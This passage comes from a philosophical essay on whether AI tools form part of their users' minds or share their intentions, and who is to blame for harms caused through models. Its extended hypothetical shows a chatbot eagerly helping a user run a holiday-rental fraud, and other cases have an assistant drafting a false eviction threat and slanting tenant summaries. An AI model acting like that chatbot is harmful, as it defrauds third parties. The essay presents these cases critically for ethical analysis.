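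Many critics prefer a weaker thesis, embedded cognition, which holds that tools strongly affect people's thinking but the thinking itself stays inside the body. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who navigates her city expertly with an AI-powered app but could hardly find her way without it. Both sides can accept every fact about her and still disagree over whether the app is part of her navigating or only a cause of it. It is hard to think of an experiment on the driver that would settle this.

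The disagreement matters less for intention than for belief. Otto's notebook contains the address, but the wish to see the exhibition and the decision to go are Otto's. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires, but the customer still has to decide to have dinner. An intention is a commitment, and stored facts, or even stored tastes, don't commit anyone to anything.

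### Devices that make or unmake a moral agent

Even if the intentions remain the person's own, a device can affect whether that person is fit to be blamed for them. Telakivi and colleagues examine this possibility for AI-extenders, AI tools so tightly coupled to a person's thinking that they may count as part of that person's cognitive system.

They distinguish an extended agent, written A[E], from a collective agent, written A+E. A[E] is a single agent, a person A whose abilities include those of the extender E. A+E is two agents acting together, if people and machines can do that at all. The difference depends on whether the device is autonomous. A delivery robot is autonomous, so it can't be an extender. A person doesn't collaborate with an extender, just as a pianist doesn't collaborate with her fingers.

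Current assistants are hard to classify. One that finishes its user's sentences as she types fits inside the brackets, but one that goes through her mail overnight, decides which customers are being difficult and writes to them looks much more like the E in A+E. The same product may do both on the same day. In *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, Pellegrino and Garasic (2020) use the extended mind to argue only that it is conceivable for AI systems to have minds of their own. They reason that if a human mind arises from a system of brains, tools and surroundings, a system with no biological parts might have a mind too. If an AI system ever did have its own mind, the case for counting the model as part of the user would be much weaker.

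Telakivi and colleagues adopt three conditions for being a moral agent. A person must be able to choose freely, be able to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and be motivated and able to act on that deliberation. For each condition, they imagine one device that supplies it and another that removes it.

Mari's borderline personality disorder is so severe that she can't make free choices until a smart shirt improves her impulse control. Reko can already make free choices, but he is busy, so he lets an app plan his days, suggest replies to his friends and tell him which tasks to drop, until he feels that he is no longer in charge of his decisions.

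Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone and can't deliberate about what to do next. A helmet that interprets faces and voices alerts him when this happens. Jari buys a memory enhancer that delights him at first but later gives him vivid memories of events that never took place, much as chatbots make up facts. He still deliberates about how he should treat people, but he does so on the basis of a false past.

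Lisa knows what she ought to do but is too depressed to do it. She becomes able to act with the help of a pump that tracks her moods and releases chemicals to lift her motivation when she needs it. Sari has always tried to do the right thing but is tired of the effort, so she lets a device make her difficult moral decisions. After a while, its prompts feel so little like her own that she stops caring whether she follows them.

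The devices are hypothetical, although the technology behind many of them exists. Most people would probably react to the cases as Telakivi and colleagues do. Mari and her shirt together seem to make up a moral agent, while Reko seems to be a moral agent hindered by a machine. Yet both devices take part in their users' thinking. Telakivi and colleagues explain the difference by treating the bounds of cognition and the bounds of agency as separate questions. A device can be part of the system that does someone's thinking without being part of the agent who acts. They suggest counting as part of the agent whatever supplies the capacities that make someone a moral agent. Mari's shirt supplies such a capacity, but Reko's app suppresses one, so it stays outside him, however large a part it plays in his thinking.

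This is a reasonable way to describe the cases, but it is little help in assigning blame by working out where a mind ends. An investigator would first have to decide whether the device left the person able to choose and deliberate, and once she had decided that, drawing the boundary would add little. Telakivi and colleagues themselves cite Clowes and colleagues, who argue that the biggest questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the same whether the device is part of the mind or only affects it causally.

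### When a company builds part of the mind

Clowes and colleagues describe a recruitment consultant, Janet, who relies so heavily on an AI system to assess candidates that it counts as part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by a trait such as sex or ethnicity. They think that if the system is just a tool that influenced her, attention falls on its developer. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own cognition, and people are normally responsible for what their cognition produces. They compare Janet with Anna, an architect who works with design software, because nobody would credit the software's creator with Anna's building.

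The comparison with Anna is less helpful than it looks, because Anna controls her software and can explain why the staircase is where it is, while Janet may have had no idea that her system was biased and no way to find out. If the bias had been in Janet's brain and equally hidden from her, she would still be less culpable than someone who rejects women as a matter of policy. So if the system is part of her mind, the discrimination could be hers without being something she intended. The embedded view doesn't clear her either, because she chose to let an untested tool decide who gets a job.

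If a model were part of its user's mind, the company that built it would have made part of that mind and could alter it at any time. Otto, by contrast, wrote his own notebook. Clowes and colleagues quote the conclusion that Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo draw from this, that manufacturers would need informed consent for any update because modifying an AI-extender would be comparable to modifying a brain.

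That is too strict for repairs. In another of Clowes and colleagues' examples, an app tells its user facts about women's basketball, and the manufacturer corrects an error in it. If the extended view is taken literally, the manufacturer has changed the user's beliefs without asking, but the user would have had more reason to complain if it had left the error alone. An update that made an assistant better at flattering people, or quicker to suspect them of dishonesty, would be different, because on the extended view the company would have interfered with its customers' judgement, perhaps that of millions of them at once. A company that tried to pass the blame to users by describing its model as part of their minds would be taking on a duty of care more like a surgeon's than that of a shop selling notebooks.

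Some philosophers would hold the person and the tool responsible together. Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, so it can fall on everything that acted together to produce the harm. According to Heersmink's summary, Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the skin bag*, answers the objection that a machine can't be punished. When the authorities take away a reckless driver's licence, they break up the partnership of driver and car, and Hanson thinks it reasonable to see the punishment as aimed at that partnership.

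Heersmink finds this valuable but points out that only the driver suffers, since the car doesn't care whether anyone drives it. He accepts that Otto and his notebook form an extended agent, because Otto uses the notebook to carry out his intentions. But he holds only the human controller responsible for what that agent does. *I Act Therefore I Live?* is stricter, and compares two notions of agency. A system of human and machine doesn't qualify as an autonomous agent under the notion based on intention. It could qualify only under a notion from enactivism, which explains agency through the way living things maintain themselves.

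Heersmink has the stronger argument about blame. A court can separate people from their tools to prevent harm without treating the tools as guilty. It might sensibly order a stalker to stay off chatbots for the same reason that it takes away a driver's licence. Hanson's causal notion of responsibility also can't identify whose intention an output expresses. And the idea of an extended culprit, taken strictly, has odd consequences. If Otto robbed a shop and could remember it only with his notebook, a judge who sent him to prison without the notebook would be punishing only part of the robber.

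Even if the machine isn't responsible for a harm, the user may share responsibility with the company that made it. Heersmink recalls that in 2012 Apple's new maps program directed drivers in Alaska onto an airport taxiway, and others in Australia off the highway and into a national park. Apple responded by removing a senior vice president. The drivers had trusted the program as Otto trusts his notebook, and telling them that the wrong turns were their own idea would have been a poor defence for Apple.

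### One letter, three senders

Suppose three landlords in different towns send the same letter, each to an elderly tenant who is behind with her rent. The letter says the police will remove her on Friday, though no court has ordered this. Each tenant packs her belongings in a panic and ends up in hospital. All three landlords have relied on the same AI assistant for years.

Omar dictated the letter word for word. He knew the police weren't coming and wanted to frighten his tenant into leaving. The assistant typed what he said and corrected his spelling. The letter expresses his intention, and he frightened her with direct intent, although he may not have foreseen that she would end up in the hospital. As with a pen, it makes no difference here whether the assistant is part of his mind.

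Petra asked for a reminder about the rent. The assistant suggested the letter and she pressed "send" without reading it, as she has done with hundreds of others. Nyholm (2023) distinguishes AI that extends people's minds from AI that enables them to behave in artificially intelligent ways, and her assistant seems to be the second kind. To her tenant, she appears to have considered the case and decided to be ruthless, but she hasn't considered it.

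The test of automatic trust, however, strongly supports counting the letter as Petra's own thought, and would support it less if she checked every line. Blame works the opposite way, because reading the letter and sending it anyway would show that she meant the threat. A defender of the extended mind can reply that people don't intend everything that happens in their minds. A man may call his wife by his sister's name, for example. If Petra had spoken the threat by a similar slip, it would have come from her mind without her intending it. She didn't intend the threat in the letter either, whether or not the letter counts as part of her mind. She intended a reminder, and her fault is carelessness, which is worse if earlier letters had given her reason to worry.

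Neil is the hardest case. He used to telephone tenants who fell behind. For two years the assistant has summarised each tenant's record for him and recommended what to do. Its summaries have made late payers sound like cheats, and he no longer telephones anyone. When the assistant suggests the letter, he reads it, knows that the part about the police is untrue, decides that such people deserve a fright, and sends it. Like Omar, he means to frighten his tenant, so the letter expresses his intention too. But it is unclear how much of his own judgement went into forming that intention.

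Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' own cognitive activity, and something similar may have happened to Neil. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges Clark's claim that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", proposing that there could also be machine cognition that humans extend. If the assistant now does all the weighing and Neil only signs, he is starting to look like an extension of the assistant's cognition.

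Whether this excuses him depends on facts about Neil, not on where his mind ends. One philosophical test of autonomy is whether a person would have resisted the way he came by an attitude if he had paid attention to it. Another is whether he still responds to reasons. If his sister mentions that the tenant's husband has just died, and Neil tears up the letter, he was still able to use his judgement and had merely stopped doing so. If no such fact can change his mind any more, he is closer to Jari with his false memories, or to the people whom chatbots have drawn into delusion.

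Telakivi and colleagues would also ask whether he took on the assistant aware of the risks. They warn that such a device can be hard to give up, because it may be addictive and the abilities it replaced may have weakened. But Neil could still make a phone call. He deserves much of the blame, as he would if he had learned his contempt for tenants from a business partner. The company's share of the blame depends on what it knew about the summaries, and that share would be larger if an update had made them harsher without his noticing.

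## Can user, developer and model share an intention?

Someone who doubts that Neil's assistant is part of his mind might still say that he and the assistant frightened his tenant together. A shared intention makes an activity something that several agents do together rather than merely side by side. If a user, a developer and a model could share one, a harmful output might express the intention of all three.

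Suppose Dennis decides to rent out a holiday cottage that he doesn't own, and tells a chatbot his whole plan. Most chatbots would refuse, but this one replies "Great, let's plan it". Over an evening it writes an advertisement, a price list and reassuring answers to awkward questions from customers. It often writes "we" and "our plan". When Dennis raises the deposit from £200 to £300, it corrects the figure in every draft and points out that one answer still promises a refund. Eleven families pay the deposit, so he makes £3,300. The company that trained the model never hears about the plan.

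If Dennis had done all this with his friend Sandra, hardly anyone would doubt that they shared an intention to cheat the families. The chatbot produced much the same words Sandra would have. Whether that makes it an accomplice depends on what it takes to share an intention, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Intending as "we"

Coordinating smoothly with someone isn't enough to share an intention with them. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) contrasts Ayesha and Ahmed, who wash the dishes together, with two unsociable people who wash theirs side by side in a cramped communal kitchen. The unsociable pair may coordinate very closely, each anticipating and politely working around the other's movements, but they aren't washing the dishes together. If coordination were enough, chatbots would be partners in almost everything people use them for, because they adapt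 to their users so readily.

The philosopher John Searle thought the difference between acting together and acting separately lay in the participants' minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells his example of people scattered about a park who run to a shelter because it has started to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements, but as a dance troupe performing there. Each dancer runs because "we" are performing the piece, and Searle called this state a we-intention. He held that we-intentions are basic, meaning they cannot be built out of intentions of the form "I will do this", but that they exist only in individual minds and require no group mind.

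On Searle's view, someone can have a we-intention even if nobody else has one. A man who thinks he is helping a stranger push a stalled car may intend that "we" push it, even if the stranger is only leaning on the car to stretch his calves, or is a hallucination. So Dennis may sincerely think of the fraud as something he and the chatbot are doing together, but that would be evidence only about Dennis. Searle also argued that a computer can give all the right answers in a conversation without understanding any of them. If he was right, the chatbot's "we" is an imitation, but that conclusion follows from his general view of computers rather than from anything specific to acting together.

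The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller gave a more detailed analysis in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), their view is that a person we-intends a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that everyone involved believes the action is possible. Dennis could meet all three conditions. He means to collect the deposits, he expects the chatbot to go on writing, and he may assume that it expects the same of him. The chatbot's messages contain a sentence to match each condition, such as "I'll draft the replies while you set up the page", but it is uncertain whether the chatbot has the intention and two beliefs that those sentences express.

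Tuomela later added that a participant can have a we-intention only if the others have matching ones. So if the chatbot has no we-intention, Dennis doesn't have one either, and only thinks he has a partner. Someone who conspires with a hallucinated person has no co-conspirator, so Tuomela's version seems closer than Searle's to what a court would want to know.

### Plans that fit together

The American philosopher Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention using only individuals' ordinary intentions and the connections between them. Suppose two people each intend that they paint their house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman says they don't yet share an intention, because their subplans, their more detailed plans for painting it, don't mesh. But people who share an intention can have different reasons for it. Politicians from rival parties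 can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists the conditions from Bratman's 2014 book. The table applies them to Dennis paired with each of his possible helpers.

| Condition | Dennis and Sandra | Dennis and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they commit the fraud together, partly through the other's intention to do so | Holds | Dennis may intend this. The chatbot's talk of "our plan" doesn't show that it does |
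| Each intends that their subplans mesh | Holds, once they agree on the deposit and on who answers customers | Imitated. The drafts fit Dennis's plan, but the model would have fitted them to almost any plan he typed |
| Each responds to what the other plans and does | Holds | Holds as far as behaviour goes, as when the chatbot spots the promised refund |
| Each one's intention persists only if the other's does, and both believe this | Holds, if neither would go on alone | Fails. Dennis could carry on without the chatbot, and a new conversation might begin with a refusal |
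| All this is common knowledge between them | Holds | Imitated at best. The whole plan is in the conversation, but that shows only that the model can draw on it |

A chatbot that answers one message at a time does badly on persistence because it does nothing between messages. An AI agent that stores a goal and works towards it for several days would do better, particularly if it reminded Dennis of his half of the work. But it would probably continue only as long as he let it, while his own plan needn't depend on the agent.

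Ludwig's criticism of Bratman changes what these results mean. He argues that persistence and common knowledge make a shared intention more stable but aren't part of what it is. In an emergency, people with little confidence in one another might still form the right intentions and succeed in acting together. Responsiveness isn't necessary either. Saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, to avoid discovery, can still carry it out together. This leaves Bratman's central condition, that each party intends the joint activity by way of the other's intention and plans that mesh at least roughly. The chatbot has its weakest claim to this intention, and what it does best, responding to its partner, isn't necessary for acting together.

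Bratman's account also faces a puzzle about control, raised by the philosopher David Velleman. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, but if Dennis alone can settle that "we" will commit the fraud, it is hard to see how the intention is shared. Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend on matters outside their control, provided they can predict those matters. Someone can intend to work on her tan this afternoon if she has good reason to expect sunshine. Similarly, Sandra can intend that she and Dennis cheat the families if she has good reason to expect him to play his part.

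The reply shows that such intentions are possible, but the sunbather shows that predicting something is not the same as sharing an intention with it. Wilfrid Sellars, from whom the later theorists took the idea of a we-intention, had already noticed that someone can plan around her influence over other people much as she plans around her influence over sticks and stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this extends one person's intention to what other people do, without any sharing. Dennis probably treats his chatbot this way. He has learned which wording gets a useful answer, and if one request fails he tries another.

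The lack of a shared intention is clearer when a user tricks a chatbot into helping. If Dennis had falsely claimed to own the cottage, nothing in the conversation would have shown that the advertisement was dishonest. A secretary who believed the same lie wouldn't share his intention to defraud, however many drafts she typed.

### The right to complain

Margaret Gilbert starts from the complaints people make when a partner lets them down. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but she wouldn't be entitled to rebuke a stranger who happened to be walking the same way. Gilbert says this is because Jack and Sue have a joint commitment, which they created by openly showing each other that they were ready to walk together. Each now owes it to the other to act accordingly, and neither can cancel the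 commitment alone.

Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether partners in a wrong such as fraud owe each other anything. Bratman describes a pillager and a lazy plunderer raiding a village. He argues that the pillager has no right to complain that the plunderer is slacking, because nobody can have an obligation to help with a raid, and concludes that people can act together without owing each other anything. Gilbert answers that the obligations still exist but aren't moral ones. Thieves do seem to feel let down by one another, and Dennis would complain if Sandra overslept and lost them a customer.

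Dennis swearing at the chatbot for a clumsy advertisement would show little, since people also swear at printers. A complaint against Dennis would be more revealing. Suppose he loses his nerve halfway through and asks for a lasagne recipe instead. Sandra could protest that they had an agreement and that she had already turned down other work. The chatbot would give him the recipe. It would probably also scold him for giving up if he asked, and stop when he told it to, but a rebuke he controls in this way gives the chatbot no claim on him.

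Many philosophers think Gilbert's rule about leaving is too strict, since a colleague who starts walking to a lecture with someone can surely leave without permission. Dennis's freedom to close the window is therefore not enough to rule out the chatbot as a partner. On Gilbert's account, the chatbot fails as a partner because Dennis owes it nothing when he closes the window. A developer could train a model to nag people who abandon their plans, and users might well feel guilty, but the nagging would be a rebuke only if the model were the sort of thing a person could let down.

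### The company that never heard about the cottage

The developer's case is easier, but the fact that the developer has never heard of Dennis does not settle it alone. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that a participant in a joint enterprise needs only a rough idea of the whole, a clearer idea of her own part, and the knowledge that she has partners, whoever they are. A forger who supplies a gang through a middleman can share the gang's aims without meeting any of its members.

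The company that trained Dennis's chatbot has no such idea of the enterprise. It presumably expects some of its customers to commit fraud, but that doesn't mean it takes part in the fraud. If it has trained its models to refuse such requests, some of its plans are meant to defeat his. Ludwig imagines two gangsters from rival families, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Both intend that they go to New York together, each knows what the other intends, and their plans are compatible until they meet at a parking lot. Yet they don't share an intention to go there, because each plans to take the other in the boot of a car. Dennis and the company both want him to have a fluent and helpful chatbot, but their plans conflict once he tells it about the cottage.

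The company may still have earned money from his subscription, but another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this doesn't make it a participant. An American graduate student studies rocket technology because the government is funding it to beat the Soviet Union in the space race. He belongs to the country and benefits from the policy, but he only wants a career and a mortgage and doesn't care who gets to the moon. By contrast, a company that built a chatbot for swindlers and advertised it to them would share at least a general intention with its customers, even if it never learned about a particular cottage.

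All three parties may have harmed the families together in another sense. The encyclopedia discusses people who jointly cause severe environmental damage as a side effect of their separate projects. None of them intends the damage, and they are too loosely connected to intend it as a group. Philosophers dispute whether this counts as acting together. Even if it does, the damage expresses nobody's intention, so such cases can't help show whose intention an output expresses.

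### Between a tool and a partner

The options so far have been to treat the chatbot as Sandra's equal or as a tool, like a typewriter. The philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel think some interactions with AI systems fall in between, and call them quasi-social. They point out that standard theories of joint action describe capable adults, but small children do things with their parents long before they can meet all the conditions in those theories. The adult does most of the planning and makes up for what the child lacks. They suggest that joint action between people and machines could be similarly lopsided, with much weaker requirements for the machine.

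This describes Dennis's evening better than either extreme. He treated the chatbot as a colleague of sorts, and it contributed things he hadn't thought of, such as the correction about the refund. But the comparison with children doesn't reduce his blame. If a man gets his three-year-old to carry a stolen bottle of perfume past the till, in some sense they did it together, but nobody would divide the guilt between them.

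*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further and argues that people and AI systems can form real collective agents. It accuses traditional theories of a category mistake, because they examine the parts for consciousness or human-like intentions when they should be examining what the whole system can do. It proposes three criteria:

- **Goal alignment:** a common set of goals guides what the parts of the system do.
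- **Functional complementarity:** the person and the AI system contribute different abilities, and achieve together what neither could achieve alone.
- **Stable interactivity:** they keep adjusting to each other reliably over time.

In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist uses an AI system to look for tumours. She learns what its confidence levels mean and where it tends to err, while her feedback gradually changes how it processes images. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary tool use by asking whether a component is indispensable to the whole system's thinking and inseparable from it. By that test, a scholar who looks things up on Wikipedia doesn't form a collective agent with its servers.

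Dennis and his chatbot would fail this test too. One evening is hardly a stable interaction, and he could have written the advertisement himself, if less well. They also have trouble with goal alignment, which the paper defines as the AI system consistently acting in line with society's ethical norms and people's long-term interests. A person and a machine could then become a collective agent by rescuing flood victims but not by swindling holidaymakers, which can't be right as a general account of acting together, since gangs are groups too. If the criterion required only a common goal, a long-running criminal partnership with an AI agent might qualify. But under the paper's account, the human member also keeps control over the system's goals, and in a fraud this would lead an investigator back to the human.

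Zhang and Varshney take the opposite view in a workshop paper, *Conceptualizing Agency*, denying that an AI tool can be the "other" that shared intention requires. They build on Anscombe's idea that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing and why without watching herself do it. A sailor hauling a rope may not know the plan, but he can defer to the captain, who does. An actor who doesn't grasp every aspect of a script can likewise defer to the playwright. If the playwright replaces the actor with an AI voice, Zhang and Varshney say, the system doesn't defer to him, and he can't defer to it, because it isn't conscious and can't recognise him as a fellow subject. They add that even a perfect simulation of such recognition wouldn't be enough.

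Their argument depends heavily on this claim about consciousness, which they assert more than defend. Their point about deferring could hold without it. Suppose a customer asks why the advertisement mentions a piano. If Sandra put it in, Dennis can refer the customer to her, and she can give the purpose she had when she wrote it. The chatbot will also give a fluent explanation, but it may be composing it on the spot from the same conversation Dennis can read himself. If models turn out to have purposes they can report accurately, this difference will shrink.

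Perhaps no single theory is correct for every case. Butterfill argues that people can make a theory true of themselves by living it out, unlike bread dough, which has no view about how it rises. One couple may treat every plan as a joint commitment and rebuke each other for lapses, while another manages with plans that happen to mesh. A different theory would then be correct for each couple. This supports the idea that Dennis and the chatbot share an intention less than it might seem to, because Dennis can't live out a partnership by himself, and the chatbot's "we" doesn't show that it is trying to live up to anything.

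### How a committee can intend what its members oppose

Some groups appear to have intentions of their own. A group agent is an organised body, such as a company, that can hold goals and judgements not reducible to those of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of the idea that such agents exist, and their main argument begins with a problem about voting.

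Suppose the developer has a safety committee of three. Under its rules, the committee must hold back a new model if both more than 10% of would-be fraudsters would get real help from the model and the company's filters would miss more than 5% of attempts. Each member makes their own estimates.

| Member | Fraudsters helped, per 100 (limit 10) | Attempts missed, per 100 (limit 5) | Hold the release? |
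|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 20: too many | 9: too many | Yes |
| Boris | 15: too many | 2: acceptable | No |
| Celia | 4: acceptable | 12: too many | No |
| Majority | Too many, by 2 to 1 | Too many, by 2 to 1 | No, by 2 to 1 |

Nobody on the committee has reasoned badly, but if it votes on every column, it will conclude that the model is too helpful to fraudsters, that the filters miss too much, and that the release should go ahead anyway. It can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two estimates and applying its rules to the results. It will then hold the release, although two of its three members think it should go ahead.

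With a third condition, a group can decide to do something that every member opposes. The encyclopedia describes three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from an airport, which they will do only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. They vote two to one that the train meets each condition, but each colleague rejects a different one, so all three personally oppose taking it. If they follow their votes on the conditions, they will still take it.

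Pettit says that groups which bind themselves in this way "collectivize reason", and that only such groups can properly have intentions. Critics reply that the members each intend to keep the committee consistent, and that these individual intentions explain its behaviour without any group mind. This is a fair objection to the claim that the committee has a mind, but a weaker one to the claim that its decision is its own, because someone who knew only what Boris and Celia wanted would predict the wrong result. A company could therefore intend something that most of the responsible staff oppose, though whether a criminal court can use such an intention against it is a separate question.

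None of this makes Dennis, the developer and the model a group agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says we should recognise a group agent only where we need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour. Companies and states plausibly meet this test, but a random collection of pedestrians doesn't, and neither do villagers who merely cooperate on some public good. Dennis, the developer and the model have no procedure for forming a common judgement or for noticing that their judgements conflict, and an observer can explain the fraud without treating the three as a single agent.

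### When no individual is to blame

List is mainly interested in a parallel between companies and AI systems. He counts anything as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. He thinks companies and some AI systems can meet these conditions, and that a company is rather like an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. But he notes that people make up a company, while they only design and operate an AI system, so the AI system's goals could more easily differ from theirs.

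Both kinds of agent can produce a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. List takes from Pettit the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Blaming the company itself would have helped to close the gap.

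List argues that people can be responsible for harm caused by an AI system if they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. But the system may cause harm even if they were all careful. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the system itself is fit to be held responsible, which means that it can make moral judgements about its choices, has the information it needs and controls what it does. The second is that its legal representatives take on full responsibility, which he calls a liability transfer. This could involve insurance or strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for harm even without being at fault.

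Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects both to banning such systems and to transferring liability for them. He thinks it would be a pity to ban a diagnostic system that might make far fewer mistakes than doctors just because it can't make moral judgements. Transferring liability seems unfair to him because a gap arises only when no person deserves the full blame, and someone would have to bear it anyway. In a company, at least some members agreed to take on special responsibilities, but it may be that neither the programmers nor the hospital has comparable control over a medical system that keeps changing after its sale. Da Silva would rather compensate patients through no-fault insurance, which doesn't hold anyone liable.

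This is a good objection to treating liability as a substitute for blame. It is weaker if liability is only a way of deciding who pays, since a company that profits from a risky product can reasonably bear its costs without anyone thinking it wicked. Insurance would have to be designed carefully, or developers would have less reason to prevent accidents. Neither List's proposal nor the objection has much bearing on Dennis's fraud, which leaves no gap because Dennis meets every condition for blame.

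Where there seems to be a responsibility gap, a group of people might be responsible even if no one person is. Taylor examined this idea in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found it of limited use, because some philosophical models of collective responsibility don't fit how people deploy AI, and others may fit but don't identify enough responsibility to remove the problems that people associate with having nobody to blame. Wood (2024) replied that, at least with autonomous weapons, some person will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI gap comes down to two older problems, one about collective agency and the other about harms to which many people contributed.

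These positions conflict less than they seem to. Wood's commander may be responsible for sending out the weapon without having intended the particular death it caused, and identifying him as responsible doesn't show that a group intended that death. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "shared" in yet another sense, for a duty that people have in common to keep questioning how they develop and use AI. That duty concerns what they should do next and doesn't require anyone to have shared an intention in the past.

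Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, considers organisations in which AI agents do some of the jobs. He thinks an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which is why nobody morally blames a dog for dirtying a carpet. A company gets its moral grasp from its human members. But he argues that it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that grasp to the action, which requires people in the right positions.

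Suppose the developer replaces Boris and Celia with AI agents, which then outvote Amina and release a dangerous model. Other people in the company may understand that this is wrong, but on Storrs-Fox's view the company might not be culpable for it if none of them could influence the decision. We could not simply blame the humans as a smaller group within the company either, because they might not form an agent of their own, just as a university's left-handed staff don't. He concludes that regulators should pay attention to where organisations place people, and that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of groups of humans and AI agents that can be held responsible for what they do.

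An awkward implication of the argument is that a company could apparently reduce its guilt by letting machines outvote its staff. List's roles partly resolve this problem, because whoever designed the committee, or authorised it to release models without human agreement, made that choice as a person and can answer for it. The same reasoning applies to a group of one person and one machine. If Dennis and his chatbot somehow counted as a group, all of the group's moral understanding would be his, so blaming the group would amount to blaming Dennis.

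### Why a partner wouldn't halve the blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz among those who explain joint action through each participant's intention to do his or her own part. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argued that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, whether or not her own part made a difference. In his view, new participants don't leave less blame for the others, though people sometimes talk as if blame were a fixed quantity. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any one crew could have stayed at home without noticeably changing the result, but each crew member helped destroy the city, and none can claim to have destroyed only a tiny fraction of it.

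Suppose Sandra did write the advertisement for Dennis. On Kutz's view, they both stole £300 from each of the eleven families, so each is responsible for the full £3,300 rather than half of it. Florida's rule on principals similarly treats someone who intentionally helps with a crime as if she had committed it. Kutz's view still allows one participant to be worse than another. Dennis may deserve more blame because he thought of the scheme and talked Sandra into it, but her involvement doesn't reduce his responsibility for the theft.

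Dennis therefore gains nothing by proving that his chatbot was a real partner, because he is responsible for all eleven deposits whether it was a partner or only a tool. The question matters much more to the developer. If making a chatbot were enough to share its users' intentions, the company would be fully responsible for every fraud users committed with the chatbot's help, including frauds the company had tried hard to prevent. Since the company didn't share Dennis's intention, any blame it bears must come from its own conduct, such as releasing a model that responds to a plan to rob holidaymakers with "Great, let's plan it".

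## What does a user who causes harm through a model intend?

Dennis's intent is easy to judge because he typed out his plan before the chatbot wrote his advertisement. Other users reveal much less. Some state a goal but don't care how the model reaches it. A few seem to have had no plan to hurt anyone until they had talked to a chatbot for weeks.

### Acting through someone else

Criminal law had a rule for people like Dennis long before computers existed. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone or something that is not itself culpable is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison, called it medicine and told her to give the baby a spoonful every night. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece,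 where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison had not reached the baby in the way she planned.

Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* explains that English law treats the planner in such a case as the principal, not an accessory. The go-between may be innocent because they don't know the facts, like the nurse, or are too young to be guilty of a crime, like her son. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's model of liability in which an AI program is the innocent agent and the user or programmer is the perpetrator. The user is like an owner who orders his dog to attack somebody.

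A court can convict Dennis without deciding whether a chatbot is an agent. If a chatbot is more like a typewriter than a dog, and so isn't an agent, then Dennis wrote the fraudulent advertisement himself and is just as guilty.

Dennis intended to reassure his customers with whatever the chatbot came up with, even though it added things he had never thought of. Intentions nearly always leave details open. A burglar who plans to climb in through whichever window is loose intends to use the kitchen window if that is the loose one, even if he didn't know the house had a kitchen on that side.

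Dennis's intention doesn't cover every harm the fraud might cause. Suppose an AI agent had run the fraud for him and sent thousands of messages, which crashed the booking system of a dentist who used the same server. The crash was neither Dennis's aim nor one of the means he had left to the agent, so he would be reckless about it at most. The mother in *R v Michael* couldn't have used this excuse, because her baby died of the poison she had chosen to kill it with.

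### What a chat log can prove

Few defendants write out their plans as Dennis did, so courts usually have to infer intent from other evidence. Gervais and Nay point out that the law has never treated intent as simply a matter of a person's inner states, and that courts routinely infer it, impute it or even resort to legal fictions. Inference is the natural method for a human user because the user has mental states to infer.

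A chat log may suggest that a user intended harm without showing which harm. In October 2025, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, charged a school therapist with attempted murder. Court documents described in CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink* alleged that she had used ChatGPT to research drug combinations that could kill or incapacitate. According to the warrant quoted in Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink*, she intended to cause "a blackout condition or incapacitation". That alleged intention fits another charge against her, contaminating a drink, better than it fits attempted murder, which normally requires an intention to kill.

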